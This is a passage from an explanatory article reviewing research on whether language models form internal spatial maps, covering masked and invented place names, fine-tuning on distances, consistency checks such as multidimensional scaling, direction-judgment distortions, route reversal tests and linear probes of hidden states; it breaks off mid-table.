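where P_R is the score with real names and P_S the score with invented ones. Gu and colleagues measure it once without the documents and once with them. Suppose a model answers 40% of the real questions and none of the invented ones without documents, and 85% and 75% with them. The gap is then 40 points at first and 10 points afterwards, so the documents make up for 30 points of what the model knew already. These figures are only an illustration, but the pattern matches the result. Giving models access to the documents narrowed the gap in some cases, but the models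 still did better in the real world than in the invented one.

A geographical version would keep every distance, road and border and change only the names. The first measurement, without documents, would reveal little about spatial representations. A model has no information about where Metrovale is, so its score should be close to chance however good its map of Canada is. The gap between its scores on real and invented names would include everything it has learned about the real places, whether as stored facts, text associations or a map. The second measurement is more useful because it shows whether a model still benefits from familiar names when its prompt contains all the spatial facts.

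To examine more closely why familiar names help, Tighidet and colleagues took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and wrote 12 questions for each. They made ten invented versions of every article, replacing names, dates and numbers under rules that kept the text coherent, so that events stayed in order and parts still added up to their totals. All nine models they tested, most from 2025 and 2026, did worse on the invented versions when the questions required reasoning and the answer depended on the replaced details. The largest drop for a single type of reasoning question was 15.7 points.

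The models' wrong answers about the invented articles were rarely the correct answers for the real ones. If the models had been giving the real answers from memory, the two should often have matched. Familiar content seems to help models reason in some way other than by supplying the answer, though the experiment doesn't identify how.

The same check would work for places. Suppose an invented map renames Toronto "Metrovale" and puts it 300 kilometres from a neighbouring city, when the real distance is 500 kilometres. A model that identifies Metrovale as Toronto and answers from memory will tend to answer 500 kilometres. If its wrong answers are scattered, stored facts are probably not the cause.

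### When the mask itself lowers the score

A model may also do worse on masked places because the masks make the text harder to read. Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026) studied this in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* because companies often remove names for privacy before sending text to a model. They used a program to replace each name with its category and a number, so that every "London" in a document became location 1 and every "Berlin" location 2. They then compared five models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, on the original and masked versions of eleven benchmarks.

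On three benchmarks of school science, common sense and instruction following, scores typically fell by less than 5 points. On a benchmark that asks models to answer from documents supplied with the question, they fell by 22 to 47 points, with GPT-4o mini losing the most. Most of these questions should still be answerable if the labels are consistent, since a reader can match location 1 in the question to location 1 in the documents. Some of the loss may come from the labelling program, which finds just over 91% of the names. If it labels a city in the question but misses it in a document, the model can no longer connect the two.

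The more capable models lost the most points. Deußer and colleagues suggest that these models rely more heavily on specific names, and a model that starts with a higher score also has more points to lose. Telling GPT-4o mini that the text was anonymised didn't help. Labels that kept different names distinct worked much better than a single marker for every name, which makes two cities impossible to tell apart.

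On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, masking lowered no model's performance and improved most models' performance. Names can apparently bring misleading associations as well as useful knowledge. Similar errors occur in geography. For example, GPT-4.1 tends to wrongly place Toronto north of Portland, Oregon. Masking the two names and giving the cities' coordinates might correct this error.

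A lower score on masked places does not by itself show that a model had been recalling the answers, because the masks may also make the questions harder. An experimenter could measure this effect by inventing two villages, giving their coordinates, and asking for the distance, once with plausible village names and once with "Location 1" and "Location 2". Nobody has written about the villages under either pair of names, so any difference in score comes from the labels. If a model loses 4 points when labels replace the invented names and 20 points when they replace "Paris" and "Berlin", about 16 of the 20 points come from knowing the real cities.

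### An unnamed city, learned from distances

Masking changes only the prompt, so the model keeps nothing it works out about Kolombo after the conversation ends. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) put the spatial facts into the training instead. It gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos code names such as "City 50337", then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 (continued its training) on about 5,000 statements per city. Each statement gave the distance or compass direction between the code name and a known city, for example that City 50337 is 16,900 kilometres from Sydney.

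No single statement identifies the city, because a distance from Sydney only places it somewhere on a circle. A second distance narrows it to the two points where the circles cross, and a third usually decides between them. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that the model couldn't infer the answer from a nearby one, and added noise to the distances so that they wouldn't exactly match published ones.

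After the fine-tuning, the researchers asked directly which city the code name stood for, with none of the statements in the prompt. Averaged over ten fine-tuned models, GPT-3.5 gave the right city 56% of the time and chose the right typical food 57% of the time when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries. The original GPT-3.5 essentially failed when it was given up to 200 of the statements in its prompt and couldn't write out its reasoning. A current model would probably do much better with the statements in its prompt, since it could recall the coordinates of the known cities and calculate the answer.

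The 2024 result was striking, but it may not show that the models have an internal map. The fine-tuned models' distances to far-away cities were off by 283 kilometres on average, slightly more than the distance from Paris to Brussels. A model with errors this large could still answer "Paris" if it favours famous cities, and all five hidden cities were famous. It would have been more surprising if GPT-3.5 had identified Orléans. Famous cities also have the most published distances. The noise rules out exact matches with these, but a model could still match City 50337 to Paris because their distances to other cities are all roughly the same.

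In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) give a simpler account of what the fine-tuning changes. They repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. Ordinary fine-tuning of all its layers hardly worked, because the model learned the distances but couldn't say which city the code name stood for. Fine-tuning a single layer worked better. They then froze the model's weights and trained only a single vector, which they added to the hidden state whenever the code name appeared. This did at least as well as fine-tuning.

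They suggest that the model already has a representation of a city such as London, which it uses to answer many kinds of questions, and that the training only finds a way to steer the code name towards it. One list of numbers is enough to do that but could hardly contain a new map. The lists differed a lot between training runs, and also from the list the researchers got by subtracting the code name's hidden state from the real city's, so there are apparently many ways to steer a model to the same city.

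If this explanation is right, the unnamed-city experiment is better evidence of what the model had already learned than of its ability to learn a layout. The model must have encoded London's approximate distances from many other cities, but it could have done so in a spatial representation or as a large store of memorized distances. Testing whether a model can learn a new layout requires teaching it places that don't correspond to any it has already learned.

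### A thousand places that don't exist

Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, scattered 1,024 invented points over a square of 100 by 100 kilometres. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, on sentences that give the distance and direction from one point to another. They left some pairs out of the training, in both directions, and then asked the model about those pairs.

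| Share of pairs in training | Error in distance | Error in direction |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.11% | 0.79% |
| 60% | 0.85% | 3.67% |
| 40% | 2.63% | 5.36% |

Stored facts can't explain these results, because the model never saw the tested pairs. Text associations are also unlikely, since the names were new symbols. That leaves a spatial representation or a calculation. The model could, for example, combine the stored steps from the first point to a third one and from there to the second, but it answered without writing out any calculation.

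Xia and colleagues also tested whether the model's hidden states encode the layout. They trained a small separate network to predict a point's coordinates from its hidden state, using 90% of the points, and tested it on the rest. With the 80% split, its predictions were off by 1.18 kilometres on average, compared with 39 kilometres for the model before training, which is about the error from always guessing the middle of the square. The coordinates never appeared in the training text, so the model must have derived something equivalent to them from the distances and directions.

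This is good evidence that a language model can build a map from text, but the training text gave far more information than a map requires. A distance and a direction from a known point fix a new point, so 1,023 well-chosen sentences would be enough to place all 1,024 points. The training text covered about 419,000 pairs, 80 per cent of the total. Web text gives far fewer distances and directions for most towns, and its distances are less consistent. The training also destroyed the model's general language abilities, so it can handle little beyond this one invented region.

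In a second stage, Xia and colleagues trained the model on the fastest routes through a road network in the same area, holding out 200 points in one of two ways. In the first, training included routes between these points and the others, but never between two held-out points. The model then found the exact fastest route between two held-out points 83.6% of the time. In the second, the held-out points appeared in no training routes at all, only in the distances and directions of the first stage. The model never found the exact fastest route, but its routes started an average of 5.3 kilometres from the right place and ended 10.2 kilometres from it, compared with 49 and 50 kilometres for a model that had skipped the first stage. The overall direction of its routes was also almost right. The layout from the first stage therefore helped with a different task, but only enough to produce approximate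 routes.

The model also recovered poorly when its routes were altered. Xia and colleagues changed one step in each of 10,000 routes that the model had got right, for instance by putting the traveller on a different road. The model's next step then used an available road in only 11.9% of cases, and on average it finished 27 kilometres from the destination. Reversing the direction of one step left it 56 kilometres away. The model recovered better at junctions where many training routes had turned. In psychologists' terms, it had good survey knowledge of where the points lie, but its knowledge of the roads was closer to route knowledge.

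### New cities in the Atlantic

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, asked what happens when a network that already has a map must add new places to it. Park trained a small transformer, the type of network behind large language models, from scratch and only on geometric tasks. The tasks involved 5,075 real cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, each identified only by a number. There were seven tasks, such as computing the distance between two cities or the angle between three, or determining whether two lines between cities cross. The network never saw coordinates, but a simple projection of its hidden states onto a plane looked like a map of the world.

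Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, which he called Atlantis. He fine-tuned the network on 100,000 examples of a single task that included these cities, mixed with its original training data, and tested whether it could use them in the other six. Training on angles improved the network's answers about Atlantis in all seven tasks, but training on distances improved only its answers about distances.

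The distance data contained enough information to place the Atlantis cities, since distances to three known cities fix a city's position, and its angles and everything else follow from that. The network could use the new distances but apparently didn't place the new cities on the map it already had. Correct distances to newly taught places, even for pairs a language model hasn't seen, may therefore not show that the model has integrated those places into a general layout. A test should also include a different kind of question, such as which of three new places lies between the other two.

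The result seems to conflict with the unnamed city experiment, where distances and directions were enough for GPT-3.5 to answer questions about food. The steering explanation could reconcile them, because City 50337 was a new label for a city the model already knew, whereas the Atlantis cities had no such counterpart. But the experiments also differ in other ways. Park's network is tiny and was never trained on sentences, and Treutlein and colleagues included compass directions. Xia and colleagues also combined distances with directions, which may be one reason their layout carried over to routes.

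Park found hints of why distances work so badly. When he trained a separate network on each task, the one trained on angles arranged the cities on a sheet, while the one trained on distances arranged them along something like threads. Fine-tuning on one task tended to help more with another when the two tasks' networks were more similar. Including some tasks in the fine-tuning made it harder for the network to fit the new cities into its map, even when the other tasks included would have helped.

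### Leaving out parts of Los Angeles and London

Invented places make recall impossible but reveal little about real cities. As a compromise, Chu and colleagues withheld parts of real cities. They collected more than 220,000 short descriptions per city from Airbnb hosts' listings, such as "Five-minute walk from the beach". They divided each city into a grid, chose 20% of the cells at random and left out everything inside them. The cells measured roughly 555 by 527 metres in Los Angeles and 1.1 by 1.3 kilometres in London.

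They fine-tuned three open models to describe a location, which they gave in several forms. One was the coordinates written as text to six decimal places. Another was a continuous encoding, a list of 144 numbers computed from the coordinates by a formula. A small added network converts this list into a form that the language model can process like a word. Text splits a coordinate into chunks of digits, so two neighbouring addresses may give the model quite different inputs. The continuous encoding is designed to keep the spatial relations between locations.

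The table shows how close the models' descriptions were in meaning to the real ones, where 1 is a perfect match. The last column is a baseline that uses no language model and copies descriptions from the four nearest listings in the training data.

| City and model | Trained places, text | Trained places, continuous | Held-out cells, text | Held-out cells, continuous | Held-out cells, copying neighbours |
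|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, GPT-OSS | 0.558 | 0.556 | 0.533 | 0.552 | 0.521 |
| Los Angeles, Qwen3.5 | 0.562 | 0.554 | 0.535 | 0.543 | 0.521 |
| Los Angeles, Gemma 4 | 0.557 | 0.552 | 0.542 | 0.545 | 0.521 |
| London, GPT-OSS | 0.566 | 0.573 | 0.552 | 0.561 | 0.531 |
| London, Qwen3.5 | 0.585 | 0.577 | 0.558 | 0.561 | 0.531 |
| London, Gemma 4 | 0.583 | 0.568 | 0.560 | 0.562 | 0.531 |

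Text coordinates did better on the trained places in five of the six rows, and the continuous encoding did better on the held-out cells in all six. This overall pattern is more convincing than any single row because the differences are small. For Gemma 4 in London, the continuous encoding led by only 0.002 on the held-out cells, and Chu and colleagues give no run-to-run variation for these scores. On a second measure, which counts shared wording, Qwen3.5 did slightly better with text coordinates on the held-out cells in Los Angeles.

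In Los Angeles, descriptions picked at random scored 0.441 and descriptions copied from the neighbours scored 0.521, so much of what looks like geographical understanding comes from adjacent streets having similar descriptions. All three models beat copying with either form of coordinates, so they learned something beyond it. When Chu and colleagues gave the location only as a grid cell number, the models did worse than copying on the held-out cells, as one would expect, because the number of an unseen cell doesn't indicate where it is.

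The models' advantage over copying grew with distance from the training data, because copying got much worse once the nearest trained listing was more than about 200 metres away, while the models' scores declined more slowly. Among the 20% of locations farthest from any trained listing, the continuous encoding scored best in five of the six city-model combinations, and a mixture of both forms scored best in the other. These distances are still short, and a listing in a withheld cell may be on the same beach as its trained neighbours. Some tests of hidden states leave out whole countries, which is much harder.

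Chu and colleagues also used the generated descriptions to train a separate program that finds the location matching a description, with modest gains. In London, the share of descriptions it placed within the most likely 1% of the area rose from 55.1% to 56.0% with the best model's descriptions, and to 55.5% with descriptions copied from neighbours.

They interpret their results as evidence that models can organise geographic knowledge as a continuous field rather than as a list of separate facts. The experiment shows that fine-tuned models can fill in gaps between known places. But the continuous encoding already contains much of the geometry, so some of its benefit resembles that of the cluster lists in ItinBench. The text coordinates better test what a model can work out on its own, and with them the lead over copying in Los Angeles was between 0.012 and 0.021.

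The models may also have known the held-out areas from their original training. Chu and colleagues found that, before fine-tuning, the models described trained locations about as badly as random guessing, and concluded that they had little knowledge of the two cities. But the task gave them only coordinates, and Truong and colleagues found that models are poor at naming places from coordinates. A model may know a great deal about Santa Monica without recognising it from 34.01 and −118.49. Fine-tuning on the surrounding streets could teach it that these coordinates are in Santa Monica, and it could then mention the beach for a withheld block because it had read about the beach in its original training. Holding out regions of an invented city, with its own beaches and stations, would rule out this explanation.

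## Checking whether many answers fit one map

Masking or inventing place names prevents a model from recalling what it has read about a place. An experimenter can also keep the real names, ask many questions about the same towns, and check whether the answers could all be true at once. Facts that a model recalls separately can contradict each other, but answers it reads from a single layout will be consistent apart from rounding, even if the layout is wrong.

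Consistency is therefore different from accuracy. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, give the example of an imaginary world in which every country lies at the North Pole and covers one square metre. Answers describing that world would be coherent but useless. A model trained on Manhattan taxi rides showed the opposite problem, since its routes were nearly always valid but the street map they implied was not.

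### From one pair of towns to twenty

The simplest check is to ask for the same distance in both directions. If a model gives 880 kilometres from Paris to Berlin and 1,050 from Berlin to Paris, no map fits both answers.

Radouane, Moreno and Tamine (2026), in *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models*, ran a related check using pairs of opposite questions. They asked eight small models, with up to eight billion parameters, yes-or-no questions about 506 electoral wards in British cities, such as whether one ward is close to another and, separately, whether it is far away. When the models had to answer without reasoning first, they got both questions right in 0.3% to 25.7% of pairs, compared with 25% expected from random guessing. Qwen3-1.7B answered 49.1% of single questions correctly but only 0.3% of pairs, so it must have given the same answer to nearly every question and its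 opposite.

This score mixes consistency with accuracy, because a pair counts only if both answers are right. Radouane and colleagues counted wards up to about 48 kilometres apart as close but didn't tell the models this cutoff. Llama 3.1 8B's answers suggest that it treated only wards within about 17 kilometres as close. If it calls a ward 30 kilometres away "far" both times, its answers are consistent but marked wrong. When the researchers marked the distance questions using each model's own threshold, Llama's share of correct pairs rose from 40.7% to 48.3%.

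One can check the distances among three towns with the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct line is never longer than a detour. Suppose a model puts A and B 300 kilometres apart, B and C 200, and A and C 600. The route from A to C through B is only 500 kilometres, so no layout of the towns on a flat or round surface fits these answers. The size of the violation matters, because a tiny error can break the rule when the towns lie almost in a row. A model that answers "500 kilometres" to every question passes both checks without knowing any geography.

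Adding directions makes the test stricter. If B lies 300 kilometres due east of A, and C lies 400 kilometres due north of A, then B and C must be about 500 kilometres apart. An answer of 650 would satisfy the triangle inequality but contradict the directions. Over long distances, the experimenter has to calculate directions on a globe. The shortest path from Rome to Philadelphia starts north-west and the shortest path back starts north-east, so both directions are correct even though they aren't opposite.

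Contradictions can also run through longer chains of answers. If a model puts A west of B, B west of C and C west of A, no map fits. Lin and colleagues asked 12 models for the direction between every ordered pair of 20 American cities, and did the same for the states. A program then looked for the west-to-east and south-to-north orders that best fit the answers, and counted the answers that contradicted them. A score of 100% means that half of all answers contradicted the best order.

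| Model | Cities, east-west | Cities, north-south | States, east-west | States, north-south |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 82.2 | 25.5 | 88.2 | 24.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | 83.9 | 17.9 | 73.8 | 20.7 |

Random answers would score roughly 80% for the cities and nearly 90% for the states. Llama 3 8B was therefore at chance from east to west, although its north-south order was fairly good. Lin and colleagues explain that many models go wrong when they compare negative longitudes, such as −82 and −91. This hints that the models were comparing recalled coordinates, since a picture of the country has no minus signs. The mistakes must have been inconsistent, however, because a model that always took −91 to be further east than −82 would have produced a mirror image of the United States without contradictions.

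### Rebuilding a map from distances

The most demanding check uses all the distances at once. There are n(n − 1)/2 distances among n towns, but a flat map of them has 2n − 3 free numbers. Each town has two coordinates, and we subtract three because shifting or turning the map doesn't change the distances. For three towns, both counts are three. For 93 towns, 4,278 distances have to fit a map described by 183 numbers, which is very unlikely to happen by luck.

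Multidimensional scaling, which Louwerse and Zwaan used on newspaper words, finds the layout that fits best. According to *Survey* (2020), an overview of the geometry behind data reduction, Young and Householder proposed it in 1938 to recover the positions of cities from the distances between them. It works like this:

1. The experimenter asks the model for the distance between every pair of towns and averages the answers for the two directions.
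2. A program puts the towns on a blank plane, for example at random.
3. It measures the distances on this draft map and compares them with the model's answers.
4. It moves the towns so that the mismatch shrinks, and repeats this until no small move helps.
5. It shifts, turns, rescales and, if necessary, mirrors the finished map to match the real one as closely as possible, since distances alone don't reveal which way is north.

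The usual measure of the mismatch in step 3 is called stress. *Dialetto, ma Quanto Dialetto?* (2024), which applies the method to dialects, gives it as

S = √[ Σ (dᵢⱼ − ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖)² ÷ Σ dᵢⱼ² ]

where dᵢⱼ is the stated distance between towns i and j, and ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖ is their distance on the draft map. A stress of zero means that the answers fit a flat map perfectly.

For the impossible triangle of 300, 200 and 600 kilometres, the best layout is a straight line with distances of 333, 233 and 567, which has a stress of 0.08. The test also detects a model that always answers "500 kilometres" if there are at least four towns, because four points on a flat map can't all be equally far apart. For four towns, the closest fit is a square with sides of 427 kilometres and diagonals of 604, which has a stress of 0.17. Real distances fit much better. In an example in *Science Visualization and Discursive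 Knowledge* (2012), flying distances between ten American cities gave a map with a mismatch of only 0.003 on a similar measure.

Stress shows how consistent the answers are with each other, and the distance between the towns' positions after step 5 and their true positions shows how well the answers match real geography.

### Ninety-three American cities

Bhandari, Anastasopoulos and Pfoser (2023), in *Are Large Language Models Geospatially Knowledgeable?*, applied the method to LLaMA-13B, an early open model from Meta. They had it complete sentences such as "The distance in kilometers between Albany, New York and Dallas, Texas is ..." for 93 cities. For each city, they treated the other 92 positions as known and used multidimensional scaling to place that city. They repeated this with other measures of closeness, and within each of nine US regions.

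| Source of the distances | Mean error, whole country (km) | Mean error, within regions (km) |
|---|---|---|
| True distances | 190 | 57 |
| Distances stated by the model | 347 | 177 |
| How often the model continued "X is near ..." with the other city | 751 | 329 |
| How often the two cities share a sentence in web text | 1,237 | 426 |
| Random | 1,440 | 483 |

The model's distances placed the cities far better than chance, and their correlation with the true distances was 0.92. Counts of shared sentences did hardly better than random, but raw counts mostly reflect fame, since New York shares sentences with nearly every city. Karkada and colleagues' account of why text contains geography corrects for how common each word is, and Louwerse and Zwaan recovered a rough map from word similarities in newspapers. Bhandari and colleagues therefore ruled out only a weak form of text association.

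Even the map fitted to the true distances was off by 190 kilometres, which is also odd, because the Earth's curvature can explain only a little of this error over the United States. The likelier cause is that the program fitted a map in kilometres directly onto latitudes and longitudes and stretched both axes equally, although a degree of longitude there is only about three quarters as long as a degree of latitude. Part of the model's 347-kilometre error probably has the same cause. The program also started with the other 92 cities in their true positions, so it never had to build the map from scratch.

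The main difficulty is that true distances always fit one map, whatever their source. A model that had memorized a correct distance table would pass every check, so correct answers are weak evidence of how the model produced them. Wrong answers are more informative. If a model's layout has Berlin one degree too far east, the model should place Berlin too far from Paris and Copenhagen, as in the earlier example, and too close to Warsaw, at 449 kilometres instead of 517. There is no reason to expect misremembered facts to follow this pattern. Bhandari and colleagues reported how far the cities landed from their true positions, but not whether the model's errors were consistent with a single map.

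### Which way is Reno?

In 1978 the psychologists Stevens and Coupe asked people in San Diego to draw a line showing the direction to Reno, Nevada, on a circle with north at the top. Most drew it to the north-east, but Reno lies to the north-west. Stevens and Coupe argued that people remember that Nevada is east of California and infer from this that Reno is east of San Diego, rather than remembering how every city lies relative to every other.

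Fulman, Memduhoğlu and Zipf (2024), in *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B this question and 13 others, including the direction from Portland, Oregon, to Toronto, which also comes from the 1978 study. In seven of the 14 questions, the position of the states, countries or continents suggests the wrong answer. The researchers asked each question ten times and told the models to give only the direction.

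GPT-4 answered 33% of the misleading questions correctly and 86% of the others. GPT-3.5 scored 16% and 86%, and Llama 2 scored 7% and 89%. On the San Diego to Reno question, GPT-3.5 was right in eight of ten tries, GPT-4 in two and Llama 2 in none.

These figures overstate the gap, because the answer key is debatable for three of the misleading questions. No model ever gave the expected answer for Portland to Toronto, Monaco to Chicago or Rome to Philadelphia. The expected answer for Portland to Toronto is south-east, since Toronto is further south. But the shortest path starts slightly north of east, so the models' usual answer, north-east, is defensible. For the Monaco and Rome questions, the models mostly answered north-west, which is the direction in which the shortest paths start. Without these three questions, GPT-4 was right 23 times out of 40.

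The question about the direction from New York to Quito, supposedly one of the harmless ones, may be misleading too, because South America as a whole lies south-east of North America. GPT-4 got it wrong all ten times, usually answering south-east, although Quito is slightly further west than New York.

Fulman and colleagues conclude that the models rely on associations learned from text, including people's misconceptions. They also report that GPT-4 misjudged Portland and Toronto even after printing the correct coordinates. A rule such as "Nevada is east of California" explains the Reno answers well, and a model could learn it from a sentence without having a map.

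However, the people in San Diego made the same mistake, and nobody would conclude that they had no spatial representation of California. Fulman and colleagues mention as background that people also tend to place Berkeley north-east of Stanford, although it lies to the north-west, because they mentally straighten the slanting Bay Area. Both mistakes are errors in a layout, and a model could similarly have a good layout of the states but only a vague idea of where the cities lie within them.

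Comparing a model's answers about distance and direction could help show whether they fit one map. Reno is about 180 kilometres from Sacramento, which is about 370 kilometres west of San Diego's longitude, so Reno can't be east of San Diego. A model with a distorted layout that puts Reno too far east should also overstate Reno's distance from Sacramento. If the model gets that distance right but still places Reno east of San Diego, it probably answered the two questions in different ways. Failing this check would count against a single layout but not against all spatial knowledge, since people might fail it too.

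### Walking back to the start

Return routes offer another check, because they must end where the original route began. In *TurnBack*, Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models walking directions for 36,000 routes in 12 cities and asked for directions back. A program traced each answer on a street map and counted it as a success if it ended within 20 metres of the original starting point.

| Model | Easy routes (%) | Medium routes (%) | Hard routes (%) |
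|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.5 | 7.6 | 0.6 |
| o3 | 12.3 | 5.2 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o | 6.3 | 2.9 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.1 | 1.8 | 0.5 |

The easy routes averaged only 925 metres and fewer than five turns. The program that drew the paths reproduced 90% to 96% of routes correctly in three test cities, so its errors don't explain the low scores.

Yet the task doesn't require a map. Suppose the way out is to walk north for 100 metres, turn right and walk 200 metres, then turn left and walk 50 metres. The way back is to walk south for 50 metres, turn right and walk 200 metres, then turn left and walk 100 metres. One can get this by listing the distances and the turns in reverse order, swapping left and right, and starting in the opposite of the final direction. Reversing the order of whole instructions fails because it pairs each turn with the wrong distance and leaves out the starting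 direction.

Luo and colleagues found that models often flip the words in this way. They wrote the prompt to discourage it because they think it avoids spatial reasoning. A missing starting direction caused 4% to 16% of the failures. Success on TurnBack would therefore mainly show careful bookkeeping, and the low scores are weak evidence about whether the models have a map of Toronto.

A smaller test gives better evidence that GPT-4o failed to keep track of position along a route. When a route went west for 100 metres, then turned right and continued for 300 metres, GPT-4o placed the endpoint south-west of the start, although a right turn from west leads north. The test had 100 routes at each level of difficulty, and GPT-4o got the overall direction wrong on 32% of the easy routes, 56% of the medium ones and 85% of the hard ones.

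Luo and colleagues attribute the failures to the architecture of language models, partly because models split coordinates into chunks of digits. That explanation seems too strong, since GPT-5.1 later calculated distances from coordinates almost perfectly. Adding a picture of the street map also raised GPT-4o's success on 200 easy routes in Toronto from 6.4% to 43.7%, though the researchers say this result doesn't show how the picture helped.

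Luo and colleagues ran the TurnBack tests in early 2025. In November 2026, Choudhary and colleagues still found that models without tools correctly answered at most 13.3% of street-level questions about finding locations and routes. But those questions required knowledge of one town, whereas TurnBack gave models the whole route in the prompt.

### A world map from one-word answers

In August 2025, in *How Does a Blind Model See the Earth?*, a blogger called henry tried to make a model's map visible by asking it separately about points all over the globe, usually two degrees apart. In the prompt, which Willison (2025) quotes, henry told the model to answer only "Land" or "Water". If the model's software gave the probability of each word, he used these probabilities to shade the point. Otherwise, he usually asked four times and averaged the answers.

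The smallest model in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, with half a billion parameters, classified everything as land. The seven-billion-parameter version produced smooth blobs roughly where the Americas, Eurasia and Oceania are, and larger versions separated Africa and South America. The best maps, such as those from Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4.1, had recognisable coastlines. The blogger deliberately didn't score the maps, so readers can compare them only by eye.

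The shapes on the map come from thousands of separate answers that fit together, and no single conversation contained the map. The blogger argues that a model relying on memorized places would show spikes of land around big cities, and that smooth blobs suggest some internal representation of distance. Several readers objected that the training text contains many tables of coordinates. Both may be right, since a small network that can't store a whole table has to approximate it, usually smoothly.

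One of the maps also contains a cross along the points where the latitude and longitude are the same number. The cross has nothing to do with continents, so the answers must depend partly on the digits. The maps also don't show that a model uses the same layout when a question contains names instead of coordinates. A reader suggested asking the same model to draw the world and checking whether the drawing has the same errors as the land-or-water map. Shared errors, such as an oversized Australia, would suggest a common source.

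### Consistency from coordinates

A model that recalls each city's coordinates and calculates distances from them, for example with the haversine formula, passes all the distance checks. The formula gives the same result in both directions, distances between fixed points always obey the triangle inequality, and multidimensional scaling returns the layout that the coordinates describe. If a model recalls Berlin's longitude wrongly, its answers are still consistent with each other, and all of Berlin's distances shift in the pattern described above. That pattern is evidence against separately stored distances, but a spatial representation and calculation from coordinates would both produce it.

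Lin and colleagues also tested invented maps of 20 points. When the prompt gave the coordinates, GPT-4o made no errors. When it gave only each point's position relative to the previous one, so that the model had to assemble the layout itself, GPT-4o's error score rose to about 73% from east to west and 72% from north to south. On the same task, the error scores of OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons at length before answering, were 0% and about 3%.

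Requiring an immediate answer, as Bhandari and colleagues did with unfinished sentences, prevents a model from writing out a calculation, but the model may still do some arithmetic internally. The experimenter can also compare a city's position on the reconstructed map with the coordinates the model gives for it. The map combines many answers, so it can be much more precise than any single distance. If each distance has a random error of about 50 kilometres, 92 distances locate a city to within about 10 kilometres, provided the other cities are in the right places.

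If a map reconstructed from the model's distance answers puts a town in the right place, but the model repeatedly gives coordinates 70 kilometres away, the distances probably didn't come from those coordinates. If the two positions agree, the model may have calculated the distances from the coordinates, or it may have derived both from the same internal layout.

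## Reading locations from a model's internal states

A model's answers alone can't show whether it has a spatial representation, so researchers have also looked for one in its hidden states. They usually train a probe, a simple predictor, to estimate a place's latitude and longitude from the hidden state for its name. If the probe also works for places outside its training data, the hidden states must contain information about where places are. That information could be a map, or little more than which country each place is in.

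### How a linear probe works

An experimenter takes a list of places with known coordinates, runs each name through the model, and saves the hidden state for the last word (or piece of a word) of the name at one layer. A linear probe then estimates latitude and longitude, each as a weighted sum of the numbers in that hidden state. Each coordinate has its own set of weights, for a total of 2 × 4,096 in Llama-2-7B.

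Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, found the weights by ridge regression:

Ŵ = arg min ( ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖² ) = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

The matrix A has one row per place and one column per number in the hidden state. Y contains the true latitudes and longitudes, W contains the weights, and I is the identity matrix. The first term in the brackets is the sum of the squared errors. The second penalises large weights, because a probe with thousands of weights could otherwise fit chance patterns in its training data. λ sets the strength of the penalty.

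Suppose the hidden state were a single number, equal to −1 for a town 20 degrees south of the average latitude, 0 for a town at the average, and 1 for a town 20 degrees north of it. The formula then gives a weight of 40 ÷ (2 + λ). With λ = 0, the weight is 20 and the probe predicts all three latitudes exactly. With λ = 0.5, the weight is 16, so the probe puts the two outer towns 4 degrees too close to the average. Ridge regression is used despite this error because it gives better predictions on new places.

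The usual score is R², which compares the probe's errors with the spread of the true values:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² ÷ Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is the true latitude of place i, ŷᵢ is the probe's prediction and ȳ is the average latitude. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe that always predicts the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. For example, if four places lie at 60, 50, 40 and 10 degrees north and a probe predicts 55, 52, 44 and 15, the squared errors add up to 70 and the squared distances from the average add up to 1,400, so R² is 1 − 70/1,400 = 0.95.

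The same errors would give a much lower R² in a smaller area such as France. For four French towns at latitudes of 50, 49, 46 and 43 degrees, the squared differences from the average latitude add up to only 30, so R² would be −1.33. A high R² for places all over the world is therefore compatible with errors of several hundred kilometres.

### From limited knowledge to a world map

The early results were modest. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, trained probes on 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 inhabitants. They compared five small language models (two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa, plus GPT-2) with Word2Vec, a set of static word embeddings. Probes on all of them were off by 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres on average, roughly accurate enough to identify the continent.

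Liétard and colleagues also trained the probes on coordinates shuffled among the cities, as a control that leaves nothing to learn. Their score is the share of this control error that the real probe removes. For example, if the error is 9,000 kilometres with shuffled coordinates and 3,000 with the real ones, the score is 0.67. When the probe was a small neural network, Word2Vec scored 0.67, the larger BERT 0.59 and GPT-2 0.42. With a linear probe, the larger BERT scored 0.56 and Word2Vec 0.50. They concluded that language models had learned limited geography, and not much more than static embeddings. They also found that the larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa did better than the smaller ones.

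Gurnee and Tegmark tested that trend on much larger models, including Llama-2-70B, which has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The biggest model in the 2021 study had 345 million. Gurnee and Tegmark collected 39,585 places from around the world, including cities, lakes and buildings, keeping only those whose Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views over three years. They also made a dataset for the United States and another for New York City. The table shows the results for Llama-2-70B on places that the probe had not seen. The last two columns give a different measure, explained below.

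| Dataset | Places | R² | Proximity error, ordinary test | Proximity error, whole area held out |
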